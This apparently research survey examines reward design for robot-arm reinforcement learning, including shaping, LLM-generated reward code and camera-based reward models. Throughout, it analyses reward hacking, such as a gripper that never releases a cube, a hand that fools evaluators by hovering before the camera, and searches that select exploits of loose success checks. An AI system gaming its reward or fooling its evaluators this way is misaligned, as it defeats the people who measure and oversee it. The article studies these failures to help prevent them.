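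Even a perfect potential function can fail if it does not suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as its potential. With this potential, the right move always has a shaped reward of zero and a wrong move has a negative one. Agents whose initial Q-values were all 0.01 learned quickly and reliably, but agents that started with values of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 1, every untried move looked better than the right one, so the agent had to keep trying them all. With initial values of −1, whichever move the agent tried first looked better than the alternatives, even if it was wrong.

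Because a neural network has no table of initial values to set, Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the rewards to match the network's estimates. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the constant. On Cart Pole, a standard test in which a cart has to balance a pole, agents with a constant of zero or below learned faster than agents without shaping, but with every positive constant tested, performance stayed close to zero.

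Small movements cause another difficulty, and this one matters for precise manipulation. With a positive potential, an improvement of size $\delta$ earns a positive shaping reward only if

$$\delta > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

In the cube example, with the gripper 2 cm away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential has to rise by more than 0.009 in one step, which means the gripper must move about 2 mm closer. If it approaches more slowly, it receives a negative reward even though it is making progress. The threshold grows with the potential, so the problem is worst near the goal, where an arm usually needs to slow down. (The paper's text says the problem is worst near the start for positive potentials, which contradicts its own formula.) One remedy is a potential that grows exponentially with progress, so that small improvements near the goal raise it more.

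The size of the potential also matters. The potential drops to zero when the agent reaches the goal, so the reward for the final step is the success reward minus the previous state's potential. If that potential is larger than the success reward, the agent's first success gives it a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this on Meta-World and Franka Kitchen tasks by setting the success reward to 1 and keeping the potential below 0.9, so the final step always gives a reward of at least 0.1. They learn the potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of images, and argue that mistakes in those comparisons will slow training without changing the best policy.

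Krack and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on manipulation tasks. They added the shaping to a yes-or-no reward for success and used a network to predict the potential from images. They trained each policy for at most a million steps and counted a task as solved if the policy succeeded ten times in a row. Most of the tasks needed either this shaping or an ordinary dense reward. No policy solved Meta-World's assembly task even with these rewards, so a shaped reward that is impossible to exploit can still be too weak to teach a task.

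### Bounds, conditions, bonuses and endings

Most hand-written reward functions for robot arms give a reward at every step for being in a good state, instead of using the potential-based form. Their designers rely on other safeguards.

The most common repair is to limit each term, usually with a tanh. If a reward grows with an object's height, the arm can earn more by lifting the object far above its target or throwing it into the air. A limit removes that incentive and stops one term from dominating the others. But a bounded term has to level off somewhere. A reaching reward of $1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres, is 0.24 at 10 cm and only 0.005 at 30 cm. An arm that starts far away gets almost no guidance, so fixing the exploit may make exploration fail. The limit also applies only to each step, so an arm that hovers near the object can still collect a large return over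 a whole episode.

Another safeguard is to count a term only while some condition holds. PickCube rewards a short distance between cube and goal only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the arm earns nothing from that term by knocking the cube towards the goal. However, the arm loses the reward when it lets go. This does no harm in PickCube, which ends with the cube in the gripper, but it is a serious problem in stacking. The agent can also exploit the condition itself. In the brick study, the condition for the grasping reward was a height, which the agent reached by turning the brick over.

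Meta-World's newer rewards soften these conditions. According to McLean and colleagues, each requirement has a score between 0 and 1, and the reward combines scores with the Hamacher product. For two scores $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - ab}.$$

If the gripper's position scores 0.9 and its grip scores 0.1, the combined score is about 0.10, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. A policy therefore can't make up for a poor grip by perfecting its position. But improving the position also earns very little reward until the grip improves, so a product gives less guidance than a sum when the policy is bad at both.

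A designer can also reward each achievement only once. An arm that receives a single bonus for grasping gets nothing more for holding on or for picking the object up again. However, the reward now depends on what happened earlier in the episode. If the policy observes only the current scene, two identical situations can lead to different rewards, and the value function cannot distinguish them. An arm that drops the object after receiving its bonus also has less incentive to pick it up again. If the designer renews the bonus after every drop, the arm can collect more reward by repeatedly dropping and grasping the object, just as the bicycle did with each new lap. Rewards that keep a persistent record of the current stage are meant to avoid both problems.

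The rule for ending an episode can undo all of these precautions. If the arm receives reward at every step and success ends the episode, it can collect more reward by stalling just short of the goal. Letting the episode continue after success, with full reward for every step at the goal, removes this incentive and favours finishing early. The reward must then be for being at the goal rather than for entering it, because an arm rewarded for entry can repeatedly push the object out and back in.

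Negative rewards can instead teach the arm to end the episode early. Suppose the arm loses 1 per step and the episode ends if the cube falls off the table. An arm that knocks the cube off after 5 steps scores −5, while one that completes the task in 40 steps scores −40. Either a large penalty for dropping the cube or continuing the episode after a drop would fix this, although too large a penalty can discourage the arm from trying at all. Potential-based shaping would not help, because the incentive to end in the right place has to come from the original reward, as Müller and Kudenko show. In some of their grid experiments with a reward of −1 per step, agents learned to return to whichever square they had been on when an earlier episode ran out of time, because the shifted potential made every ending look attractive.

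### Switching from dense to sparse

A designer can also start training with a dense reward and then switch to a sparser one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this Dense2Sparse in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, and they make the switch after a fixed number of episodes.

Their purpose was to cope with inaccurate measurements. In their simulation, a seven-jointed arm had to reach a block or lift it 4 cm off a table, and a neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. A dense reward based on these estimates is slightly wrong at every step, while the sparse reward depends only on whether the arm has completed the task or one of its stages.

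These are the success rates on the lifting task, each averaged over three training runs:

| Reward during training | Success |
|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 60% |
| Dense throughout, from estimated positions | 65% |
| Dense, then sparse | 99% |
| Dense throughout, from exact positions | About 99% |

The last row supports Luo and colleagues' explanation. The same dense formula worked well once its measurements were exact, so the formula was not holding the policy back. On the easier reaching task, they also turned the camera 10 degrees after training the network that estimates positions. Success under the sparse reward fell from 95% to 33%, but the policy that switched rewards still succeeded nearly every time.

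The sparse reward for lifting also rewarded partial progress. It gave 1 per step for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, so the experiment does not show that a policy can continue on a reward for final success alone. It also provides little evidence about reward hacking, because neither the dense nor the sparse policies are reported to have found an exploit.

In principle, switching from a dense to a sparse reward should stop some exploits. A policy that has learned to hover beside an object for the dense reward gets nothing for hovering after the switch. If it also succeeds now and then, the sparse reward will favour those successes. But if it has never succeeded, it receives no reward at all and is back to searching by chance, with habits that may make the search harder. It therefore makes more sense to switch once the policy has reached a certain success rate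 than after a fixed number of episodes.

### Two sets of rewards for Meta-World

Meta-World has two complete sets of dense rewards for the same tasks, which allows a rare comparison. The designers based the older set on a single reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. That reward led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear the wall, move above the goal and descend again. For other tasks, the designers removed the steps that did not apply.

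The newer set has a mostly separate reward for each of the 50 tasks. Its designers wanted rewards that PPO, a standard algorithm, could learn from within 20 million steps, that prescribed as little as possible about how the arm should move, and that had similar sizes on every task. They also wanted each reward to depend only on the current state, whereas the older reward also depended on whether the gripper had closed earlier. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the tasks.

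The two sets differ enormously in scale. On the pick-and-place task, the older reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the newer one runs from 0 to 10. At some point the newer set replaced the older one without any clear record of the change, and researchers went on comparing results from both. McLean and colleagues restored the two versions and tested the same algorithms on each. The three in this table train one policy on many tasks at once and differ in how the tasks share the network. The figures are success rates in percent, over ten training runs:

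| Algorithm | 10 tasks, older rewards | 10 tasks, newer rewards | 50 tasks, older rewards | 50 tasks, newer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

All three did better with the newer rewards, and PaCo's success on ten tasks nearly tripled. The size of MOORE's gain on 50 tasks is uncertain, because a separate table in the paper lists it at 72.0% with the newer rewards. The mix-up also distorted the algorithms' ranking. An earlier publication reported MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization on ten tasks, but it compared MOORE's result on the newer rewards with Soft Modularization's on the older ones. When both train on the newer rewards, MOORE is slightly behind.

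McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement to the value function. One network has to predict returns for every task, which is hard when a good step earns a reward of over a thousand on one task and far less on another. In a test with another multi-task algorithm, the network's prediction error was much lower under the newer rewards, and the success rate was higher. Results from meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, also support this explanation. The meta-learning method MAML, which estimates returns with a simple fitted formula that handles large numbers, did about equally well with both sets of rewards. However, the two sets differ in more than scale, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from scale.

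These results show how easily a policy learns, not whether the older rewards caused more hacking. A policy that fails because its value estimates are poor has not exploited the reward. Evidence of hacking would be policies that earned a high return without doing the task, and the researchers do not report looking for any. Multiplying all the rewards in a task by the same positive number also doesn't change the best policy, so a reward of 1,200 is no more open to exploitation than a reward of 10 if everything else is in proportion.

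McLean and colleagues write, however, that on some tasks, optimising the older reward would never have produced a high success rate. This suggests that some of the older rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, as might happen if the designers had adapted a reward from a different task. But they do not say which tasks these were or what the arm did instead.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually design a reward by trying one, watching what the agent does, and adjusting it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 22 of 24 practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. The resulting reward can suit one algorithm and its settings but work badly with any other.

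Booth and colleagues ran their experiment in a small grid world, not on a robot. An agent has to spend as much time as possible fed, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents were fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical order. One reward produced about 12,600 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8.

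They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly loose, since a reward could count as overfitted even if it was the best choice for the other two algorithms.

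The interviews revealed a habit that probably matters more for robotics. Most participants chose the four reward values by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, as a sign of partial progress, and subtracted 1 per step for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 every step there and would risk getting thirsty on the way to the food. The arm that holds its brick likewise collects a reward for partial progress that it would risk by trying to finish the task.

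Results from a grid world with four reward values don't show how often people make this mistake with robot arms. In such a small world, a designer can also calculate the best policy exactly and see that the reward is wrong, which nobody can do for an arm with seven joints. For an arm, a designer can instead list a few unwanted behaviours, such as hovering, holding on or knocking the object off the table, and add up the reward each would earn over a full episode.

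Testing a reward with a second algorithm is also worthwhile. Meta-World's newer rewards were developed by adding requirements until PPO learned each task, which could have tied them to PPO. But the multi-task algorithms in the comparison, which build on soft actor-critic, improved too, so these rewards are useful beyond PPO. Researchers who tune a reward while developing their own method, and then use it to compare that method with older ones, lack this evidence that the reward works for other algorithms.

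## Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of the trial and error of reward design. A model can write a reward as a short program, read the results of training on it, and revise it. Whether this prevents reward hacking depends mostly on how the system chooses between versions.

### From a task description to a reward function

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system of this kind, which is built around GPT-4. The model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, such as the positions of the fingertips and the object, but no existing reward. The prompt also includes general instructions, the same for every task, to write a Python function that uses only those variables and returns the total reward and the value of each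 term.

The system then repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Some of them crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. The PPO algorithm trains a policy from scratch on each function that runs.
3. The system scores each policy with the benchmark's own measure of success and keeps the function whose policy scored highest.
4. A program turns the training record into text. It lists the value of every reward term at regular points during training, next to the success rate and the episode length.
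5. GPT-4 reads the best function and its record, and writes 16 new functions.

Under the instructions for the last step, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and shrink any term that is much larger than the others.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, for as many as 400 reward functions and training runs. Each search took less than a day on eight graphics cards. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by having a model rewrite the robot's controller after every trial, without reinforcement learning. The tradeoff is lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

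One revision shows what GPT-4 can do with the training record. Two simulated hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. In this experiment, GPT-4 started from the human-written reward,

$$r = 1 + u - d_R - d_L, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 2x & \text{if } d_R < 0.7 \text{ and } d_L < 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_R$ adds up the distances from the right hand's fingers to the kettle's handle, $d_L$ does the same for the left hand and the bucket's handle, and $x$ is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle, all in metres. The record showed $u$ hovering around zero and almost no successes. GPT-4 changed $0.5 - 2x$ to $1 - 2x$, multiplied the term by five, and compressed the two finger distances so that they mattered much less. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

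GPT-4's stated reason for the change was scale, but the old formula also had a worse fault. When the spout was more than 25 cm from the bucket's handle, $0.5 - 2x$ was negative, so the hands lost reward for properly gripping both objects. The new formula has this fault only beyond 50 cm.

### How Eureka compared with human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks. Nine came with the Isaac Gym simulator and involve walking and flying robots as well as arms and hands. The other 20 are manipulation tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers, using PPO settings tuned for the designers' rewards.

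Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, or 83% overall. The paper's abstract gives this widely quoted figure as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperforms human experts, but it includes ties.

The comparison favours Eureka in one respect, because Eureka chose from up to 400 functions using the same measure that was later used to compare it with the human rewards, while each human reward was the single version its designers had published. GPT-4's first attempts were on average worse than the human rewards, so its advantage came from the search. Two rounds of 16 functions produced better results than a single round of 32. When Ma and colleagues removed the term-by-term record and gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

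Long tasks remained difficult even with better reward code. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen through a repeating sequence of orientations. A policy trained from scratch on Eureka's reward could not complete a single cycle. The hand learned to spin the pen for many cycles only after it had practised turning it to random orientations, with the same reward function in both phases.

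### The robot that would not let go

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in a similar way but relies on people for feedback. An expert first writes a compact outline of the simulator's objects and variables. GPT-4 then turns an instruction into reward code, either without an example or with an expert's reward code for a similar task. If the code crashes, GPT-4 uses the error message to fix it. After training, a person watches videos of the policy and describes in ordinary words what should change.

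Xie and colleagues tested rewards written by GPT-4 on ten Meta-World tasks and seven from ManiSkill2, an earlier version of ManiSkill. On 13 of the 17, policies trained with these rewards learned about as fast as those trained with expert-written rewards and had similar or higher success rates. GPT-4 could not write a reward in one attempt that reliably taught cube stacking, and its reward for pushing a swivel chair worked only when the model was given an example. Examples helped largely because they showed how to divide a reward into stages. When the researchers removed the stage conditions from the expert-written rewards for six tasks, the rewards failed on the three harder ones. Later methods such as ARM-FM and RoboStep have language models generate staged rewards.

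The cube-stacking task produced the clearest documented exploit of a generated reward. The instruction required the gripper to have released the cube by the end, and GPT-4 wrote that condition into the reward's success term. But the trained robot put the cube in place and kept holding it.

The code explains why this could happen. With the cube in position and still in the gripper, the robot earns about 3 per step: 1 for having the gripper at the cube, 1 for the grasp and 1 for the cube's position. When the fingers open, the last two terms vanish and the robot earns about 1 until the cube counts as still. It then earns 5. Suppose the cube takes $m$ steps to settle, letting go always works, and the episode has no time limit. Letting go has the higher discounted return only if

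$$(1 - \gamma^m) \times 1 + \gamma^m \times 5 > 3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma^m > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Xie and colleagues used discount factors of 0.85 with PPO and 0.95 with another algorithm, SAC. At 0.85, holding on to the cube yields more discounted reward than letting go if the cube takes five or more steps to settle. At 0.95, the threshold is 14 steps. Any risk of knocking the cube over further favors holding on. The same gap in rewards kept the arm in the Lego study from stacking its brick, and GPT-4 reproduced this gap in a function that described the final goal correctly. The robot may also never have tried letting go, which would be a failure of exploration.

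The person giving feedback wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." GPT-4 changed the code to give a reward of 5 once the cube was still and in position, even if the gripper still held it, and 10 once the gripper had let go. The robot then succeeded some of the time. The person next asked for a denser reward that would make success more stable, and GPT-4 added a term for how far the gripper was open. These two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example, but helped less when it had started without one. The experiment used three reward functions per setting. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, using only the videos and learning curves, not the code.

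Some flaws in generated code do no visible harm. In one sample, written without an example, GPT-4's reward for opening a cabinet door adds 1 at every step in which the door's handle is still, even if the door is closed and untouched. A robot that opens the door loses that reward while the door is moving, and gains only 0.4 per step for each radian by which the door is open. Whether opening the door earns more than leaving it closed depends on how long opening takes and how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards. Policies trained on code written without examples nevertheless opened the door.

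This makes it hard to say how often generated rewards are exploitable. Xie and colleagues checked 200 generated functions by hand and found errors in 13% of those written without an example and 10% of those written with one. But these were programming errors, such as references to nonexistent variables. A function that runs without error but rewards a robot for standing still would have counted as correct.

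### Testing the checks before training

*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write checks for the parts of a task instead of a full reward formula. The model, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is given one picture of the starting scene and one of the finished task. It infers the goal, divides the task into subtasks, and writes a script for each one that checks from a camera image whether the subtask is complete. The agent receives a bonus for each completed subtask. Running a script takes much less computation than querying the model about every image, and people can read the script.

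Before training starts, each script must report success on both expert demonstrations and on fewer than 10 of 100 runs of random behaviour. This test rejected several bad scripts. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, the first script counted the subtask as complete when the agent was near the key, which happened in 43% of random runs. The replacement checked whether the key had disappeared from the image, which happens when the agent picks it up. In a task about sorting blue blocks into a yellow square, the test rejected a script that treated all the blocks as one large object, whose centre often fell inside the square.

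The test is useful and easy to run, but random behaviour exposes only some faults. A faulty check that 5 of the 100 random runs satisfy would pass the test. A learning algorithm could then get a reward in one episode out of 20 through the fault, which may be far easier to find than the real subtask. A fault that random movement never triggers also passes, and a policy may still reach it after long training. Venuto and colleagues describe another weakness. If a script detects only one of several red blocks, the experts will still satisfy the check because they put every block in its bowl, but so would a robot that moved only the detected block. Venuto and colleagues suggest also requiring that the check is first satisfied near the end of the expert's run, since a script that tracks a single block would report success too early.

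The evidence on robot manipulation is limited. Venuto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a block and to slide one, and adding the bonuses to the sparse reward generally raised the success rate. On three harder tasks, including putting blocks in bowls, they used the scripts only to score existing policies. The scores separated random and poor policies from expert ones, but none of those policies had been trained against the scripts, so training had not pushed them to exploit the scripts.

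### What the success measure leaves out

Selection by a trusted measure does remove one kind of reward hacking. If a policy earns a high return by hovering over an object, it scores zero on the success measure, and Eureka drops the reward function that produced it. Write $F$ for the success measure and $\mathcal{A}(R)$ for the policy that training produces with reward $R$. The search looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R)).$$

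This makes $F$ the proxy. Anything that raises $F$ without doing the task can now win the search, however sensible the reward code looks.

The success checks in Eureka's two-handed benchmark show how much room this leaves:

| Task described to GPT-4 | The check passes when | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 5 cm of the bucket | Whether the kettle tilts or any water lands in the bucket |
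| Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | The object is within 20 cm of the bucket | Whether the object is inside |
| Stack two blocks as a tower | Both blocks are close to their target positions | Whether the hands have let go |

The rise from 11% to 91% on the kettle task therefore means the hands learned to bring the spout to the bucket. They may have poured as well, but neither the reward nor the check depends on pouring. The human-written reward also omitted it, so GPT-4 did not introduce the omission.

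A larger search is more likely to select a policy that exploits a loose measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each reward function independently has a 2% chance of leading to a shortcut that scores higher than any policy that does the task as intended. The chance that the search finds and selects a shortcut is then 28% with 16 functions, 80% with 80, and over 99.9% with 400. A search that improves the average reward can therefore also find flaws in $F$ more reliably.

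GPT-4 writes each reward function from the task description and receives the success measure only as a score, so most of its functions should at least be attempts to reward the intended behaviour. A policy trained directly on a loose check gets no such guidance. However, when the description and the success measure conflict, the search selects by the measure. For a task named DoorOpenInward, the benchmark describes an open door that has to be closed, but the check passes when the handle distance exceeds 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. The search would then keep whichever reward function led the policy to open the door.

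Choosing reward functions by their results also lets through mistaken formulas that happen to work. One function that Ma and colleagues print, for turning an object in a robot hand, has a term meant to measure how closely the object's orientation matches the target. A simulator can record the same orientation with either of two signs. With one sign the term favours the target, but with the other it gives a perfect match the same value as an orientation half a turn away. The policy trained with this function still beat the one trained on the human-written reward. The search has no step that would detect the error, which might matter with another object or algorithm.

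*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka cannot define good performance itself. Much of the newer work instead improves the search for reward functions. *MLREF* (2026), for example, reuses parts of earlier reward functions and organises the search as a tree, using the same total training as Eureka on 17 walking and manipulation tasks. It runs the search three times and returns the reward function from the best run, which adds another round of selection.

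*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (October 2026) used as a baseline a version of Eureka in which an agent also writes the success measure. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, first builds the task environment and an evaluator. Both then stay fixed while the agent searches for a reward function, in two rounds of two candidates each. Fixing the evaluator stops the agent from loosening it when the rewards fail. But if the agent misunderstood the task when it built the evaluator, the same misunderstanding can appear in the reward, and the search will not detect it. For a new task with no existing benchmark, a person should therefore spend more time checking the evaluator than reading the reward code.

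### Gentle contact and other unstated requirements

People who ask a robot to stack cubes seldom mention that it shouldn't crush the cubes. Language models are trained on enough text about robots to include some safeguards unprompted. Xie and colleagues' instructions also list a penalty on the robot's actions as a typical part of a reward, and many of the generated functions include one. In a function for turning a tap, GPT-4 labelled the penalty as protection against damage to the robot.

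The action penalties are weak evidence of gentleness. When GPT-4 was given an example to follow, its reward function for opening a cabinet door weighted the action penalty at one millionth. Other terms are worth several points per step, so the penalty has no practical effect. An expert's reward function for pushing a chair uses the same weight. An action penalty also measures commanded movement, and an arm can press hard on an object even when the commanded movement is very small.

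GPT-4 could not easily have done better, because the variables listed in Xie and colleagues' prompt include positions, speeds and a test for a grasp, but no contact forces. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that generated reward code is reliable only if the available variables capture the intended task. To get gentle contact, the designer has to add force to both the variables and the success measure. If force is only in the reward, a search like Eureka's will tend to discard a reward function that produces gentler contact whenever the robot succeeds slightly less often with it. This is a realistic concern, because a stricter force limit lowered success rates in ManiSkill-HAB.

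Neither Eureka nor Text2Reward scored its manipulation policies on contact force, so how roughly robots trained on generated rewards handle objects remains largely unmeasured. The best evidence that such searches miss unstated requirements comes from a simulated humanoid learning to run. Ma and colleagues had a person ask GPT-4 for the reward and comment on the resulting policies, in place of the automatic record. The first policy moved in squat jumps. After the person commented on this, the next policy waddled with its body close to the ground, and the one after that hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 fixed the hopping, it dropped the penalty for a low body that it had added a round earlier, and the person had to ask for it again.

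Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of the final policy and of the best one from the automatic search. The final policy, shaped by comments, ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait, and a large majority preferred it. The success measure for this task was forward speed, so the automatic search would have rejected the policy most people preferred.

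## Rewards judged from camera images, and how agents fool them

The people who commented on the running humanoid saw faults that its reward didn't account for. A person or a trained model can also supply the whole reward by scoring video of the robot, so nobody has to write a formula or read exact positions from a simulator. But the score then depends on how the scene looks to a camera, and a scene can look right when the robot has achieved nothing.

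### Human comparisons and the hovering hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which clip was closer to the behaviour they wanted. A neural network learned a reward from the answers. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

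$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

so a clip whose total is 1 higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the answers. Meanwhile the agent trains on the predicted reward, and people compare new clips of whatever it has learned.

OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators preferred these clips. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

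The reward network correctly learned which clips people preferred, but people couldn't tell from a single flat image how far the hand was from the object. The lines gave them that information, and a second camera probably would have too. Neither would help with something that no camera shows, such as how firmly the fingers grip.

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when people give feedback only early in training, so the reward network is not trained on the agent's later behaviour. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. A reward network that fits early behaviour well can therefore fail on the behaviour the agent later learns from it.

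### Comparing the picture with the instruction

People are too slow to score millions of steps, so researchers turned to pretrained models. The simplest method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training makes the embedding of a picture point in nearly the same direction as that of a matching caption. If $e_l$ is the embedding of the instruction and $e_{o_t}$ that of the camera image at step $t$, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

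$$r_t = \frac{e_l \cdot e_{o_t}}{\lVert e_l \rVert\,\lVert e_{o_t} \rVert}.$$

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this reward in a method called VLM-RM, which could also filter out parts of the embedding unrelated to the goal. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead compared whole videos, scoring the robot's attempt by its similarity to a demonstration.

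These scores have no fixed scale. When Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tried RoboCLIP on Meta-World in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of a thousand. The researchers had to rescale the scores for each task before they could train a policy on them.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what CLIP's similarity score responds to. They captured images of five Meta-World tasks from three cameras, and the embeddings grouped by camera instead of by task. When an expert controller pressed a button, the score fluctuated and often fell as the arm got closer to the button. When they compared images of the five tasks with the five instructions, the correct pairs scored only slightly higher than the others. An arm can therefore change its reward by changing how the image looks, whether or not the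 task advances. Irrelevant movements also tend to earn small positive scores, which an agent can collect throughout an episode.

Their method, MARVL, first fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on 500 Meta-World images from several viewpoints, so that the embedding depends less on the camera. It then filters the embedding. Let $d$ be the embedding of a goal image minus that of the starting image, and let $x$ be the change in the embedding since the start. MARVL replaces $x$ with

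$$x' = \left(\alpha\,\frac{d\,d^{\top}}{\lVert d \rVert^2} + (1-\alpha)\,I\right)x,$$

which keeps the part of the change that points from start to goal and multiplies the rest by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a change of lighting that moves the embedding in some unrelated direction has a tenth of its former effect.

Finally, MARVL sets a threshold $\theta$ from the scores in the first 10,000 steps of training and gives a reward of $\sigma(\kappa(\tilde{r}-\theta))$. Here $\tilde{r}$ is the filtered score, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets its steepness. If the curve is steep enough, scores well below the threshold receive almost no reward, so small accidental matches no longer add up to much. Because the threshold is set so early, it screens out the accidental matches of a nearly untrained policy, but a trained policy may find ones that score above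 it.

In tests on eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL matched the benchmark's hand-written dense reward for pressing a button and closing a window, and beat it for pushing an object and opening a door. When Zhou and colleagues removed the threshold, success at pressing the button collapsed during training. The collapse is consistent with the agent turning to collecting accidental matches, but the curve alone can't rule out unstable learning. The comparison is also weak evidence about camera rewards used alone, because MARVL adds its score to the simulator's own reward for success, which an agent that only raised its similarity score would miss.

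### Asking a model for a verdict

In RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, a vision-language model (VLM) replaces Christiano's human evaluators. It compares pairs of images, and a network learns a reward from its choices. Zhang and colleagues note that such comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate progress scores but give no usable reward until a second model converts them. The VLM also relies on the same kind of flat images that misled the human evaluators, so the method does not solve the hovering-hand problem.

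A more direct method is to show the VLM a few frames of an episode along with the instruction, and ask whether the robot has succeeded. The answer, 1 or 0, serves as a sparse reward. As with other sparse rewards, the agent has difficulty finding a success, and the VLM's answers are sometimes wrong.

Progress models give partial credit. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs to watch a whole episode and score its final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after training models to predict different kinds of reward on three robomimic tasks and fine-tuning policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on yes-or-no predictions of success did much worse.

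Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, scored individual frames during the episode. They trained three versions of the same VLM: one to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal, one to estimate progress in tenths from 0 to 1, and one to detect whether the task is complete. They took the labels from each frame's position in time, so nobody had to label anything by hand. For example, a frame 30% of the way through a successful video counts as 0.3 progress.

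Time is a rough substitute for progress, because a demonstrator who pauses still moves up the scale. Training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302, but the trained model picked the right tenth in only 13.9% of cases. Training barely changed the completion model's accuracy, which rose from 69.2% to 69.4%.

How the score enters the reward matters too. Wu and colleagues query the model every ten steps and reuse its score at each step in between. Under their progress reward, an arm that stops in a position that looks far along in the task keeps collecting a high score, just as the arm in the brick study kept collecting reward for holding its brick.

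### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a policy makes genuine attempts at a task and succeeds with probability $p$. The reward model accepts a share $t$ of its successes and a share $f$ of its failures, so the average reward is $pt + (1-p)f$. Now suppose some other behaviour never succeeds but looks right on camera, and the model accepts it with probability $a$. Genuine attempts earn more only if

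$$p > \frac{a-f}{t-f}.$$

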